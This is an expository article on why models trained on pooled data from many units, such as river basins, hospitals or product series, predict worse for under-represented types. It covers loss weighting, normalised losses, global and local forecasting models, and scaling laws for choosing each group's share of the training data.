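# Bias toward over-represented entity types in models trained on pooled data

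## Pooled models and uneven data

A pooled model is a single predictive model fitted to the combined records of many units, such as patients, hospitals, river basins, app users or people who rate a chatbot's answers. Some kinds of unit usually supply far more records than others, and the model then tends to predict worse for the kinds that supplied few. Researchers in medicine, hydrology and machine learning have all encountered this problem, mostly using their own terms ("subgroups", "clients", "domains").

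An *entity* is the unit that records belong to and that predictions are made for. An *entity type* is a set of entities that share some trait relevant to the prediction. In a model that forecasts how many beds each hospital will need next week, the hospitals are the entities, and small rural hospitals might be a type. In a model that forecasts each patient's blood sugar, the patients are the entities, and patients with diabetes might be a type. River basins are a cleaner example because forecasts can be checked against measured flow if there is a gauge at the point where the basin drains into the river. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, includes types such as arid basins (492) and snow-dominated basins (109).

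A *local model* uses only the records of one entity or one type. A *pooled model* has one set of parameters, trained on the records of all entities. A *personalised model* also shares information across entities, but adapts its predictions to each. The distinction between pooled and personalised models is not always clear in practice. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) compared versions of an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network built for sequences such as daily rainfall), each trained on all basins at once. One version had only the weather as input, so it would give identical forecasts for two basins with identical weather, even if their soils differed. Other versions also took in fixed traits of each basin, a mild form of personalisation that let forecasts differ between such basins even though they shared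 the same parameters.

### Why pool at all

Most entities have too few records to support a model of their own. *Entity Aware Modelling* (Ghosh, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for personalised prediction, treats this as the main difficulty of the field. In its set-up, some entities have abundant data, some have a handful of observations and some have none. A local model is feasible for the first group, unreliable for the second and impossible for the third.

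Pooling also improves predictions. *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019), named after a public data set of American river basins, found that predictions kept improving as more basins were added, even when the training set already held hundreds. Data from one river evidently helps a model predict others. Forecasting centres now use pooled models too. The flood model in *AIFL* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is a single LSTM pre-trained on 40 years of weather data across more than 18,000 basins.

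The trouble is that the same input can produce different responses in different entities. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of two basins that receive the same amount of rain and send very different amounts of water downstream, because their soils and land cover differ. Likewise, the same diabetes medication can have quite different effects in two patients, depending on how often they exercise. In symbols, a plain pooled model predicts the response as

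$$\hat{y} = p_\theta(x),$$

where $x$ is the input (rain, medication) and $\theta$ the shared parameters. The real response also depends on the entity's own characteristics $z$, so the model ought to have the form

$$\hat{y} = p_\theta(x, z).$$

If $z$ is missing, and nothing in $x$ gives it away, no choice of $\theta$ can be right for both basins.

Ghosh and colleagues' claim that "trivial merging" of everyone's data will fail to perform well is too strong as a general rule. *Continental-scale streamflow modeling of basins with reservoirs* (2021) found that basins with large reservoirs got slightly better predictions, and fewer outright failures, from pooled training than from a model trained on those basins alone. This held even though large reservoirs change how a river responds to rain, which would seem to favor a separate model.

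Even when the entities' characteristics $z$ are known and supplied to the model, it can be biased toward certain types because the training set is "imbalanced in the types and occurrences of entities", according to the survey. The survey describes this as a common difficulty but provides no experiment to support the claim.

### Few entities, or few records each

The survey's phrase covers two imbalances. An entity type may have few entities in the data, or many entities with few records each. Suppose a hospital network pools a million records, of which 50,000 come from rural hospitals. These could come from five hospitals with 10,000 records each, or from 500 hospitals with 100 each.

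Rural hospitals supply 5% of the records in both data sets, but those records are spread over very different numbers of sites. With five hospitals, the model can fit those five closely but has little data on how rural hospitals differ from one another, so it may predict poorly for a sixth. The 500 clinics cover that variety well, but 100 records per clinic are too few to estimate much about what is peculiar to any one of them. The first network should therefore recruit more hospitals, while the second would do better to keep collecting from the clinics it has.

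In the extreme case, the training data contains no records of a type. *EvoBench* tests this by sorting basins into six clusters by their physical traits, then predicting each cluster with a model trained on the other five. The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The LSTM scored 0.674 on basins it had trained on and 0.484 on basins from the held-out clusters. A variant built to make more use of each basin's traits did worse on familiar basins but fell by only 0.105, to 0.529. The test removes the basin's own records along with those of its whole type, so the drop cannot be attributed to the missing type alone.

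Both imbalances differ from *label imbalance*, where one outcome is rare. For example, deaths may make up 1% of records at every hospital, rural or urban. A common fix is to count each death more heavily in training. But if rural hospitals supply 5% of the deaths and 5% of the records, they still have 5% of the total weight after this fix. The two problems can also occur together. Half of a hospital's records may come from women, but very few from women having heart attacks.

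### Under-represented relative to what?

The *share* of a type $g$ is the fraction of training records that come from it, $n_g/N$, where $n_g$ is the number of records from $g$ and $N$ is the total. Whether a share is "too small" depends on what it is compared with, which papers often don't state.

One comparison is with the population the model will serve. Krabbenhoft, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing placement bias of the global river gauge network*, did this for rivers. They set 32,091 gauges against a map of nearly 3 million river segments and compared the two on 13 traits, including climate, river size and nearby population. For each trait they computed the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the distribution among gauged segments to match the distribution among all segments. Gauges turned out to favour large rivers that flow all year, rivers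 regulated by dams, and basins where many people live. Rivers that dry up for part of the year are common worldwide but have few gauges, so a type can be rare in the data and ordinary on the ground. (The study counts gauges, not years of measurement, so it bears on the number of entities and not on the records each one has.)

A group's share of the data can also be compared with an equal split. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a medical data set meant to cover adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even if pregnant people made up the same 5% of the sample, the model would have less data about them than about other adults, and would probably be less reliable for them.

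The under-represented group in a dataset is sometimes an unexpected one. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023) studied step counts and other phone and wearable data from MyHeart Counts, an American heart-health study. Most users in that data had an unhealthy body-mass index, so those with a healthy one counted as the minority group. Among the minority groups, women and users with diabetes, joint problems or hypertension fared worst.

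### Training error counts records

Training a model means choosing the parameters that make its training error as small as possible. The usual training error is an average over records:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(i,t) \in D} \ell\big(\hat{y}_{i,t},\, y_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs of entity $i$ and time $t$ with a measured outcome, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs. The penalty $\ell$ compares the prediction $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ with the measured value $y_{i,t}$, often by squaring the difference.

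*Physics-Guided Fair Graph Sampling for Water Temperature Prediction in River Networks* (He, Kutscher and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared version to predict stream temperatures in the Delaware River Basin in the eastern United States. Days without a measurement drop out of the sum, so a stream with 3,000 measured days would contribute a hundred times as many terms as a stream with 30. This weighting follows from where people took measurements, not from a decision about which streams matter more. Each type's weight in the average is its share of the measurements.

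### Representation bias and aggregation bias

Suresh and Guttag list seven points at which a machine-learning project can go wrong, from the state of the world recorded in the data to how people use the finished system. Two of these matter most for pooled models.

*Representation bias* occurs when the training sample under-represents part of the population and the model generalises poorly to that part. This can happen because developers sampled the wrong population (patients in Boston for a model used in Indianapolis), because they sampled unevenly, or because the group is small to begin with, as with pregnant patients. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, is a real example. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were markedly worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from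 Pakistan or India.

*Aggregation bias* occurs when a model assumes a single distribution of outcomes given inputs, $p(Y \mid X)$, for entity types whose distributions differ. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier draft of the framework, gives a medical example. Doctors use HbA1c, a blood test, to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and studies suggest that its levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model that predicts complications from HbA1c may not be the best model for any group, even if every group has the same number of records.

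So a model can make more errors on one type than another even when each supplies an equal share of the data. When one type is scarce and the types also respond differently, the model can end up fitted to the dominant population, which is the usual worry about pooled data. It matters which bias is present because the two need different fixes. If a type is scarce, developers can collect more data from it or, if they can't, use a training method that gives its records more weight. If types respond differently, the model needs some way to treat them differently. Some developers hide the type from the model in the name of fairness, which prevents it from doing so.

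When a pooled model does poorly on one group, it is seldom clear whether the group has too little data or follows a different pattern. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) reports that LSTMs struggled in that basin, in southern Africa. Data there are limited, which could explain the result. But the paper also suggests that transfers of water between basins may affect the flow, in which case rainfall and river flow would be related differently in the Limpopo than in most basins. More records of the same kind would ease the scarcity but might do little to help the model account for the transfers.

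### Who bears the errors

If poor districts have few river gauges, a flood model fitted mostly to rivers elsewhere may underestimate their floods, and the people there may get a late warning or none. Ghosh and colleagues raise this possibility when they suggest checking river-flow predictions by local income, but they do not measure it. In the nearest measured case, He and colleagues found that a neural network predicted stream temperature less accurately in the parts of the Delaware basin with lower household incomes and fewer college-educated residents. They warn that such errors could skew environmental policy and the distribution of subsidies. Scarce records may be only part of the cause, because their network also passes information between neighbouring streams, and they argue that this step adds its own bias.

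Most available flow records come from the Global North. In *The Effect of Geographical Bias in Streamflow Gauge Distribution*, Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg (2026) estimated how much the uneven placement of gauges worldwide reduces model accuracy. The three work at Google, and their analysis builds on the company's flood-forecasting model. They calculate that a gauge in every basin would raise the NSE by about 0.1 on average, and that Africa would gain the most.

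They also found that a basin's aridity affects forecast skill more than whether the basin has a gauge. Other results are consistent with this. *EvoBench* has more than four times as many arid basins as snow-dominated ones, yet the LSTM scores almost equally poorly on both, at 0.50 and 0.47. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports worse scores in under-represented regions such as Africa and Australasia, but adds that under-representation by location is not enough to predict a poor score, possibly because some of those regions share a climate with well-measured ones. A town on a dry African river may therefore get a bad forecast because the region has too few gauges, or because dry rivers are hard to forecast anywhere, and new gauges would help only in the first case.

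## How averaging the training error favours the common type

New gauges would bring in more data from dry rivers, but a pooled model can favour the common type even when no type is short of data. The cause is the training error itself. Sorting the records by type turns the average over records into a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g w_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

Here $L_g$ is the average error on records of type $g$, and its weight $w_g$ is that type's share of the records. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions does not change the weights. If some setting of $\theta$ minimises every $L_g$ at once, the weights make no difference. Otherwise a lower error for one type means a higher error for another, and the weights determine the trade-off between them.

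### One slope for two types

Suppose type A supplies 90% of the records and follows $y = 2x$, while type B supplies 10% and follows $y = x$. In both types $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no noise. The pooled model is a line through the origin with slope $b$. For type A its prediction is off by $(2-b)x$, and since $x^2$ averages 1, the mean squared error is $(2-b)^2$. The same reasoning for B gives

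$$L(b) = 0.9\,(b-2)^2 + 0.1\,(b-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $b = 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9$. The error is then $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for A and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for B, which is 81 times as large. The data are unlimited here, so this difference doesn't come from having too few records of B.

For slopes that differ by $d$, and inputs with mean 0 and variance $v$ in both types, the best single slope is the share-weighted average of the two. It misses A's slope by $w_B d$ and B's by $w_A d$, so

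$$\text{error}_A = w_B^2\, d^2 v, \qquad \text{error}_B = w_A^2\, d^2 v, \qquad \frac{\text{error}_B}{\text{error}_A} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^2.$$

The average error over all records is $w_A w_B\, d^2 v$. With $d = v = 1$, as in the example, different shares give:

| B's share | Best slope | Error for A | Error for B | Ratio | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
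| 30% | 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 5.4 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 | 0.0099 |

The ratio is a poor guide to how badly the model does on B. As B's share falls from 10% to 1%, the ratio grows more than a hundredfold, but B's error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Most of the increase in B's error happens well before B becomes rare. The average error falls as B's share shrinks, so the model appears to improve overall while getting worse for B.

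The errors in the table are *excess* errors, which exclude noise that no model could predict. Real outcomes include that noise. If it has variance 1 for both types, the measured errors are 1.01 and 1.81, and the ratio drops from 81 to 1.8.

A more flexible model would not help. With squared error, the best possible prediction at a given $x$ is

$$f^*(x) = \sum_g w_g(x)\, f_g(x),$$

where $f_g$ is the true relation for type $g$ and $w_g(x)$ is the fraction of records with that input that come from $g$. In the example 90% of the records at every $x$ come from A, so even a very large neural network given only $x$ would learn a slope of 1.9. This is the case in which Ghosh and colleagues are right about the trivial merging of data.

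### When the pull disappears

If both types have the same relation between input and output, and the model can express it, one setting of the parameters is best for both, whatever their shares of the training data. If the model can't express the relation, the shares still matter. Suppose flow rises slowly with rain while the soil is dry and steeply once it is soaked, along the same curve in every basin. A straight line fitted mostly to wet basins will follow the steep part of the curve and do badly in dry basins. A model that allows a bend would fit both.

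The pull also disappears if the type is an input and the model can use it to change the slope. Let $z$ be 1 for B and 0 for A. Adding $z$ to the linear model as a separate term gives

$$\hat{y} = bx + cz,$$

which only lets B have a different intercept. In the example the outcomes of both types average zero, so the best $c$ is zero and the slope stays at 1.9. An interaction term is what solves the problem:

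$$\hat{y} = bx + cz + e\,zx.$$

With $b = 2$, $c = 0$ and $e = -1$, the model fits both types exactly, but it is now two separate linear models written as one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) make the same point in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* about pooled linear models that have an indicator for every series and interactions with that indicator.

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, mixed simulated series from four versions of a chaotic process and gave several pooled models a label for the version. The label reduced the average percentage error of a recurrent neural network from 38.27 to 36.68, and it also improved a simpler neural network and a model built from decision trees. The error of a pooled linear regression stayed at 38.89, as expected if the label only shifts the intercept. This is weak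 evidence, though, because separate linear models for each series scored 39.31, so linear models fitted these series poorly however they were grouped.

### Large values count for more

Squared error adds a second weighting that has nothing to do with the number of records. Take a shop that sells 1,000 units a week of one product and 10 of another, and a forecast that is 10% too high for both. The squared errors are $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and $1^2 = 1$. If $s_g$ is the typical size of type $g$'s values and $r_g$ its average squared error relative to that size, the pooled objective becomes

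$$L(\theta) = \sum_g w_g\, s_g^2\, r_g(\theta).$$

A type can therefore dominate training without being common. If 80% of the shop's products were slow sellers like the second one, their weight would still be only $0.8 \times 10^2 = 80$, compared with $0.2 \times 1{,}000^2 = 200{,}000$ for the best sellers.

In streamflow the favoured basins are the wet ones. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* introduced a loss meant to stop large humid basins from outweighing small arid ones:

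$$L_{\text{norm}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b} \frac{1}{(s_b + \epsilon)^2} \sum_{t} \big(\hat{y}_{b,t} - y_{b,t}\big)^2.$$

Here $B$ is the number of basins, $t$ runs over the measured days in basin $b$, and $s_b$ is the standard deviation of that basin's flow over the training period. The constant $\epsilon = 0.1$ keeps the loss from becoming extremely large in basins whose flow hardly varies.

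Changing the loss mostly helped the basins with the worst forecasts. For an LSTM given only weather data, the mean NSE over 531 basins rose from 0.24 to 0.39, and the number of failures (basins with an NSE of zero or less) fell from 44 to 28. The median barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.59. An LSTM also given the basins' fixed traits failed in only 6 basins with ordinary squared error and 2 with the new loss, so supplying the traits prevented more failures than changing the loss did. Part of the gain in the mean was to be expected, since the new loss is close to the evaluation score. The paper also lists other reasons for low scores, such as bad input data and basins that behave unlike any others.

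*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) uses this loss to keep highly variable basins from dominating training. ECMWF uses a close variant, which it describes as making all basins contribute equally whatever the size of their flow. The variant does correct for the size of the flow, but it still averages over records, so basins with long records count for more, as do types with many basins. Normalising therefore removes $s_g^2$ from the objective but leaves $w_g$.

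In the two-slope example, dividing each type's error by the variance of its outcomes would improve the fit for B and worsen it for A. A's outcomes have variance 4 and B's have variance 1 (ignoring $\epsilon$), so the weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.225 and 0.1. The best slope moves from 1.9 to about 1.69. B's error falls from 0.81 to 0.48, A's rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and the average over records rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

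Normalising the loss has another drawback. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) prove in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* that a model trained this way generally estimates a weighted mean, in which series with little variation count for more, instead of the ordinary mean. Suppose half the series average 10 with a standard deviation of 10, half average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the inputs do not distinguish the two groups. Training on ordinary squared error gives a forecast of 6, while weighting by the inverse of the variance gives about 2.1. A water manager who added up such weighted forecasts would greatly underestimate total flow. The constant $\epsilon$ limits the effect by capping each record's weight at $1/0.1^2 = 100$, but does not remove it.

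Normalising across basins also does not give equal weight to the days within a basin. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports that in 22 arid basins the NSE often differed by more than 0.5 between training runs of the same model. Flow in these basins is zero on most days, so a few peaks dominate the score.

Sales forecasters more often rescale the data than the loss. They divide each series by its own scale, train on the result and multiply the forecasts by that scale. Rescaling can do more than reweighting. In the two-slope example, dividing A's outcomes by 2 turns $y = 2x$ into $y = x$, the same relation as B's, so a single slope fits both types perfectly without an interaction term. But the method needs each entity's scale at prediction time, and an unmeasured river has no recorded scale.

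Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested rescaling with a neural network on a range of data sets, including a retailer's weekly profits per product and monthly sales of car parts. Rescaling reduced the average error by 5% when they measured each series relative to its own scale, but raised it by 2% in the original units. When they also gave the network the scale as an input, the 5% reduction remained and the error in the original units fell by 0.4% instead of rising. Whether rescaling is worthwhile depends on what the forecasts are for. A shop that wants every product in stock should care about relative errors, while one planning total warehouse space can reasonably let the best sellers dominate the average.

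### Global and local forecasting models

Forecasters call a pooled model *global* and models fitted to one series each *local*. Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that for any finite set of series, and any method of fitting local models, there is a single function that produces exactly the same forecasts as the local models. Global models therefore don't require similar series, although forecasters long assumed they did.

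In the proof, a forecasting function takes the history of a series as input. If all the histories differ, one function can map each to the forecast its local model would have made, much like a lookup table. If two histories are identical, the local method produces the same forecast for both, so the function can return that forecast for either series.

The two-slope example is consistent with this because the model's only input there is $x$, and no function can return both 2 and 1 at $x = 1$. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give a similar case, in which a model has to predict ice-cream sales and umbrella sales from temperature alone. Their guarantee holds again once the model is also given past sales. Likewise, a single earlier pair of $x$ and $y$ would show whether the slope is 2 or 1, but the model must be able to use that information. A linear model given the earlier pair as extra inputs would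 keep its slope of 1.9 (if $x$ is independent from one time to the next), because it cannot multiply the current $x$ by a slope calculated from the earlier pair.

Matching the local models also takes a longer memory. Two series can have the same last 12 values and differ before that. Local models may then make different forecasts, but a global model that looks back only 12 steps cannot. Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue that global models can afford the extra complexity. For $K$ independent series with $N$ effective observations each, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

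$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{C + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the training data, and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new data. The complexity $C$ is the logarithm of the number of functions available in training. Choosing one of three functions for each of $K$ series gives $3^K$ possible combinations, so the $C$ of local models grows with every series added, while that of a global model stays fixed. One global model can therefore be as complex as all the local models together and still have the same guarantee.

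However, the guarantee covers only the average error over all series, which can be low even when the error for a rare type is high. For a single series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman instead conclude that the local model has the better guarantee if both approaches choose from the same functions, because the global model must also fit the other series.

Global models mostly did better in their experiments. On 617 monthly series from an old forecasting competition, a single linear model with 25 parameters beat local methods, one of which needed about 1,600. Global models did less well on the full M4 competition data, which mixes 100,000 series from many fields, recorded at intervals from an hour to a year. With only the last 12 values as input, the global linear model had a scaled error of 0.93 and a global neural network 0.81, against 0.76 for the best local method. Adding each series' recording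 frequency and other features as inputs brought the network level with the local methods (0.760 against 0.762).

Hewamalage and colleagues simulated their series, so they knew how alike the series were. In one experiment each data set held 100 series, and each value depended linearly on the previous three. Pooled linear regression was the most accurate method when all the series shared the same coefficients. Local models, each fitted to a single series, were the most accurate when every series had its own coefficients, provided each model had 180 observations to learn from. The pooled regression then had an error 9% higher than the best local model, and using the previous ten values instead of three did not reduce it. The best recurrent network, which used ten, had an error 4.8% higher than the local model.

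Global models did better on series with non-linear patterns. On one set of varied chaotic series, the recurrent network had an error of 6.8%, compared with 10.9% for local linear models and 12.0% for the pooled regression. Because the local models there were linear, the comparison reflects linearity as much as pooling. Global models also did better than the more complicated local models on short series. In these experiments every series was different, with no majority type, and the reported errors are averages over all series. They show how variety affects the overall error, but not which series are forecast less accurately when one type is common.

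Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that a suitable global model exists, but, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, that does not make it easy to find. A lookup table reproduces the local forecasts for the histories it contains and is useless for any other. A developer also has to choose a kind of model before training, and that kind may be unable to express the right function, as with the linear models above. In that case, training produces the share-weighted compromise.

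Even when a model could fit both types, doing so lowers the average error only slightly if one type is rare. With B at 1% of the records, replacing the single line with a model that fits both types would remove an error of 0.98 for B but lower the average by only 0.0099. A developer who compares the two models by average error on a small, noisy test set could easily miss the difference and keep the simpler one.

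## How scarce data and gradient training raise a rare type's error

The share-weighted compromise would exist even with unlimited data. In practice, a rare type is also at a disadvantage because the model has few records from which to learn what is peculiar to that type, and because gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, tends to fit the common type first.

### Bias, variance and noise

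Imagine that a hospital network could collect its training data many times over, with different patients each time, and train a new model on each data set. The models would disagree somewhat about any given patient. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use this idea to split each group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g.$$

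For squared error, the noise is the error that the best possible predictor would still make, given the inputs and the patient's type. The bias is the squared distance between that predictor and the average prediction of all the models. The variance is the average squared distance between a single model's prediction and that average. The gap in error between two types is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. The rate of wrong classifications splits in a similar way, except that variance lowers the error on cases that most of the models get wrong, because a model that disagrees with the majority is right on those cases.

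More records reduce the variance. They reduce the bias only if the model is flexible enough to use them, and they do not reduce the noise, which falls only if someone measures a new variable. In the two-slope example, all of type B's error was bias. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal errors on both only if it gets new information or does worse than it could on at least one of them.

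A developer can estimate the variance by retraining the model on random resamples of the data. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because nobody knows the best possible predictor. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_g(n_g) \approx \alpha_g\, n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g.$$

The first term shrinks as records accumulate. The floor $\delta_g$ is the noise plus whatever bias would remain with unlimited data.

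One study used census records to predict whether American adults earned more than $50,000 a year. About two thirds of the records come from men. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating the fitted curves gives a gap of about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. Yet the model made more errors overall on men, the common type. One estimate of the noise was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, so men's incomes were probably harder to predict from the available variables.

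Their second case was a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but Hispanic patients, one of the smallest groups at 3.4%, had the lowest error, which scarcity can't explain. The error was much higher for Black patients, although the two groups had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%).

Scarcity looks like a better explanation for the third case, predicting book ratings from the text of reviews. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely, but nobody collected the extra reviews. Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting data is often enough to make a model fairer, and the book reviews support this better than the other two cases do.

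In preliminary tests, training a separate classifier for each group raised both groups' errors because each classifier was trained without the other group's records.

### A scaling law with two sample sizes

The curves above depend only on a group's own records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the total number of records, $n$:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

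The first term is error that only records from type $g$ can reduce. Its size depends on $\sigma_g$, and $p$ determines how quickly it falls as those records are added. With $p = 1$, doubling the type's records halves the term, while with $p = 0.2$ it falls by only 13%. The second term is error that records from any type can reduce. The floor is again $\delta_g$. If each type has its own local model, $\tau_g$ is zero. If type makes no difference to the outcome and the model reflects that, $\sigma_g$ is zero and only the total number of records matters.

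A linear model shows where the two sample sizes come from. Suppose every type has the same slopes $\beta$ on $d$ inputs, but each type has its own intercept $c_g$:

$$y = \beta^\top x + c_g + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1. The model knows each record's type and fits all of these parameters by least squares. All $n$ records help to estimate the slopes. Only the $n_g$ records of type $g$ help to estimate its intercept, which is in effect an average over those records and so has a variance of about $1/n_g$. Rolf and colleagues derive the expected error as

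$$\text{error}_g = 1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right).$$

With 10 inputs and 10,000 records, of which 20 come from type B, the slopes add about 0.001 to every type's error. The intercept adds 0.05 for B and 0.0001 for the common type. Adding 10,000 more records of the common type would leave B's error almost unchanged, but adding 20 more records of B would halve the intercept's contribution to B's error.

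Leaving out B's intercept can even reduce the error. If B's true intercept differs from the common one by 0.2, a model that ignores the difference has a squared bias of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on B, which is less than the variance of 0.05 from estimating the intercept from 20 records. If the difference is 0.3, the squared bias is 0.09 and estimating the intercept is worthwhile. Making the type an input therefore reduces bias but adds variance, and with few records the added variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

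### The best share for a small type

A developer who can choose whom to sample may want the mix of records that gives the lowest average error over the population. Let $\gamma_g$ be type $g$'s proportion of the population and $\alpha_g$ its share of a training set of fixed size. The mix affects only the first term of the scaling law, so the task is to minimise

$$\sum_g \gamma_g\, \sigma_g^2\, (\alpha_g n)^{-p}.$$

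At the minimum, one more record must lower the average by the same amount whichever type it comes from. This condition gives Rolf and colleagues their formula:

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

For a population that is 90% type A and 10% type B, with $p = 1$ and equal $\sigma$, the best share for B is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.1}}{\sqrt{0.1} + \sqrt{0.9}} = \frac{1}{1+3} = 25\%.$$

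The table gives the part of the error that depends on the mix, in units of $\sigma^2/n$.

| B's share of the training data | Error for A | Error for B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 100 | 10.9 |
| 10% (proportional) | 1.11 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 25% (best average) | 1.33 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Proportional sampling and an equal split give the same average error but very different errors for B. With proportional sampling, an extra record from B lowers the average error nine times as much as one from A. Even a developer who cares only about average error should therefore over-sample the small type. Rolf and colleagues prove that, with equal $\sigma$, this holds for every type whose share of the population is smaller than an equal share.

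The 25% figure depends on the assumptions, though. If A's $\sigma$ is three times B's, the best share for B drops to 10%, its proportion of the population. B's best share also drops if new records have sharply diminishing returns. With equal $\sigma$, it is about 19% for $p = 0.5$ and 14% for $p = 0.2$.

### Five data sets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five data sets, each with two groups. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%.

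| Data | Groups | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 photographs | Animals, vehicles | Moves by air or land |
| ISIC skin images | Patients aged 55 and over, under 55 | Benign or malignant |
| Goodreads reviews | History, fantasy | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Online course records | Up to secondary education, more than that | Earns a certificate |
| Adult census records | Women, men | Income over $50,000 |

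The average error was nearly flat over a wide range of mixes, even though the errors of the two groups often changed a lot. The average rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs were of animals, or when less than 20% of the skin images came from older patients. A developer can therefore often change the mix to reduce the worse-off type's error with little increase in the average.

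The scaling law followed the overall trends, but its parameters were unstable. The fitted values of $p$ ranged from 0.02 to 0.54. They usually differed between the two groups of a data set, although the formula for the best share assumes they are equal. Very different parameters could also fit the same errors. Rolf and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the individual estimates.

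They also tried to use the law to plan a new, larger training set. From a pilot sample of 2,500 Goodreads reviews per genre, they estimated which mix would give the lowest worst-type error. Averaged over ten pilots, the recommended mixes had a lower worst-type error than proportional sampling or an equal split, and the average error was no higher. But for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% depending on the pilot sample, so a project with a single pilot could easily get a useless answer.

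Another of the law's assumptions, that extra records never hurt, does not hold for the skin images. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 means the model ranks every malignant image above every benign one.

### Weighting the records a type already has

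Developers who can't collect more data can still change how much each record counts. Rolf and colleagues compared ordinary training with reweighting, which makes each type count in proportion to its share of the population. On the two image data sets, they also tested worst-group training, which minimises the highest error of any type. Both methods helped most when one type made up almost none of the training data, and the benefit mostly disappeared at the best mix of records. Worst-group training reduced the types' errors more than reweighting did, and at some extreme mixes it also lowered the average error. On the other three data sets, reweighting made little difference to the course and census models, which used random forests (averages of many decision trees), and made the Goodreads model worse.

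This pattern makes sense if weights partly compensate for a bad mix. Counting each of ten records ten times gives them the influence of a hundred records but adds no information. Any quirk in those records also counts ten times, so a large weight increases the variance. Both methods improved accuracy less than a well-chosen mix of records would have.

### Imprecise risks in small ethnic groups

Doctors often need the risk of one particular patient, so they need to know how precise that estimate is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, show how to calculate the expected precision before collecting any data. For a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of an outcome, the variance of a patient's prediction is

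$$\operatorname{var}\big(\operatorname{logit} \hat{p}\big) = \frac{1}{n}\; x\, I^{-1} x^\top.$$

Here $x$ lists the patient's predictor values, and the matrix $I$ measures how much information an average record contains about the model's coefficients. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every patient, but the rest of the expression tends to be larger for patients with an unusual combination of predictors.

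One example is a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, with three yes-or-no predictors. The standard minimum sample for such a model, meant to make it reliable on average, is 453 patients. The rarest combination of predictors occurs in 1.2% of patients, or about five of the 453. Those patients have a true risk of 49%, and the 95% interval around their estimated risk would run from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to at most 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients. That may be unnecessary, because if doctors offer preventive treatment to anyone with a risk above 6%, every value in the wide interval leads to the same decision.

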